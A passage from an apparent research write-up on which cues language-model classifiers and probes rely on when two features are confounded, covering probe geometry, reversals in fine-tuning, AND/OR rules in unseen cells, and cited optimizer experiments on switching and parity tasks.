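A cue's strength depends on the training method as well as the text. The rankings of cues by strength for fine-tuning and for probes had a correlation of only 0.63. Single inserted marks, such as a random string of characters, were much stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the average activations.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the pattern. Let a be the difference that feature A makes to the average activations, and b the difference that B makes. In the training data, the two classes differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in this direction. Where A is present and B is absent, the activations lie on average at (a − b)/2 from the centre of the four cells, so the probe's score is

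½ · ⟨a − b, a + b⟩ = ½ · (|a|² − |b|²).

If this is positive, the probe follows A. The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. Reversing the tie between the features changes the sign of b throughout but does not change the result.

In fine-tuning, reversing how two features were tied together sometimes changed which one the model learned. It learned mood when one class contained confident, happy passages and the other hedged, sad ones, but confidence when the moods were swapped. The same happened when sycophancy was tied to hedging or to remarks in parentheses. Assigning each feature a single strength can't explain this, because s_A − s_B is the same whichever way the features are tied. These reversals were most common between features with similar directions in the activations, but the researchers found no conclusive explanation.

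The researchers are cautious about the results, partly because AI systems did most of the work. People designed the experiments and spot-checked the passages and headline numbers, but nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. They worry most about the generated text, because a systematic flaw in the passages could affect every contest that involves a particular feature. Repeating the test on other language models with the same passages would not reveal such a flaw.

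### AND, OR and weighted sums in the unseen cells

The margin shows which feature wins, but not always the form of reliance. Suppose the log-odds for A are 8 in one unseen cell and −2 in the other. The margin is 3, so A wins, but the classifier follows A only in the first cell. Its labels match either AND or OR, depending on which cell that is. A margin of zero is ambiguous in the same way as a shape bias of 50%. The classifier may weigh the features evenly, or it may follow an AND or OR rule with equal confidence in both cells.

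Across the contests, the difference between the two cells had a median of 1.3 and a mean of 1.8, while margins in clear contests were often between 5 and 20. The labels can follow AND or OR only if half of the difference exceeds the size of the margin, so a difference of 1.3 requires a margin below 0.65. Most clear contests therefore probably ended with labels that followed one feature in both cells. Contests with narrow margins, and the minority with large differences between cells, could have ended differently.

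Even a clear winner need not have full reliance. Suppose the log-odds are a weighted sum,

w_A · A + w_B · B, with each feature coded as +1 or −1.

The margin in the unseen cells is then w_A − w_B. Weights of 10 and 0 give a margin of 10, and so do weights of 15 and 5, although only the first classifier ignores B. New passages from the two familiar cells would distinguish the two classifiers, because the log-odds there depend on w_A + w_B, which is 10 for the first and 20 for the second. For probes, the calculation with a and b suggests that some reliance on the weaker feature is normal. If a and b are at right angles and a is three times as long as b, B still gets one ninth of the weight of A.

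Averages within a cell can also hide conditional reliance. If the average log-odds are 1, the classifier might slightly favour A for every passage, or it might strongly favour A for half of the passages (log-odds of 11) and B for the other half (log-odds of −9). Reporting how often the answer matches each feature, separately for different topics or writing styles, would help to detect the second case.

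Results were also ambiguous when the two features were nearly equal. In about 40% of these fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage, and its accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers conclude that it used neither feature. A classifier that follows AND or OR also gives the same answer in both unseen cells, but it correctly classifies the cells seen in training. Accuracy on those cells would therefore show whether a run had failed or had learned one of these rules.

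The best evidence for AND and OR rules may come from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers trained on three combinations of the two features instead of two. Suppose the intended feature A is lying and the shortcut B is an emotional tone. The training data contain emotional lies, unemotional truths and unemotional lies. Because the unemotional lies are labeled "lie", they rule out "B alone" and "A AND B". The remaining rules, "A alone" and "A OR B", give different labels to emotional truths, which the OR rule labels as lies. If the third combination is emotional truths instead, the remaining rules are "A alone" and "A AND B", which give different labels to unemotional lies.

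Adding a third cell shifted reliance towards the intended feature in nearly every pair, and the classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the shortcut's strength exceeded the intended feature's by more than about 12.7. Most failures involved behaviours such as lying. Results for new passages from the third cell would show how many of the failures were AND or OR rules, because a classifier following either rule would label those passages correctly. A classifier that also fails on them still relies on the shortcut and has at most memorised the exceptions, as networks can do with the rare waterbirds on land.

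### When the labels require a combination

Other experiments label the data by rules that require the network to combine cues, because no single cue predicts the label perfectly. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks with one hidden layer on several such rules, including a switch, and compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Because the data determine the rule, these experiments test whether a network can learn it, not whether training would favour it over a simpler rule that fits equally well.

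In the switching task, each input belongs to one of three modes, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. Each mode has its own pair of cues, coded as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the active pair. A network that uses this rule must rely on different cues in different modes. The inputs also contain noise and a cue that predicts the label in training but not in testing.

In the rarest mode, networks trained with SGD with momentum scored 55.6% and those trained with Muon scored 67.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Their overall accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point because the rarest mode makes up a tenth of the data. A network can thus learn the switch for common contexts and largely miss it for a rare one.

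Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights for the background noise during training, so the noise still entered the network but only through its initial random weights. Accuracy in the rare mode rose to 84.9% with SGD and 84.4% with Muon, so Muon's advantage disappeared. Since the rule and the frequency of the modes stayed the same, the low accuracy of the original networks came at least partly from how they adapted to irrelevant inputs.

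They found that these networks could combine only a limited number of cues. In a parity task, the label is the product of k cues, so every cue is pivotal at every input, and any smaller set of those cues gives no information about the label. All three optimizers they compared did well up to k = 8. At k = 10, accuracy was between 75% and 85%, and from k = 13 it was close to guessing. The cues still contained enough information for an ideal classifier to predict the label at least 90% of the time, but the networks failed to learn the rule.
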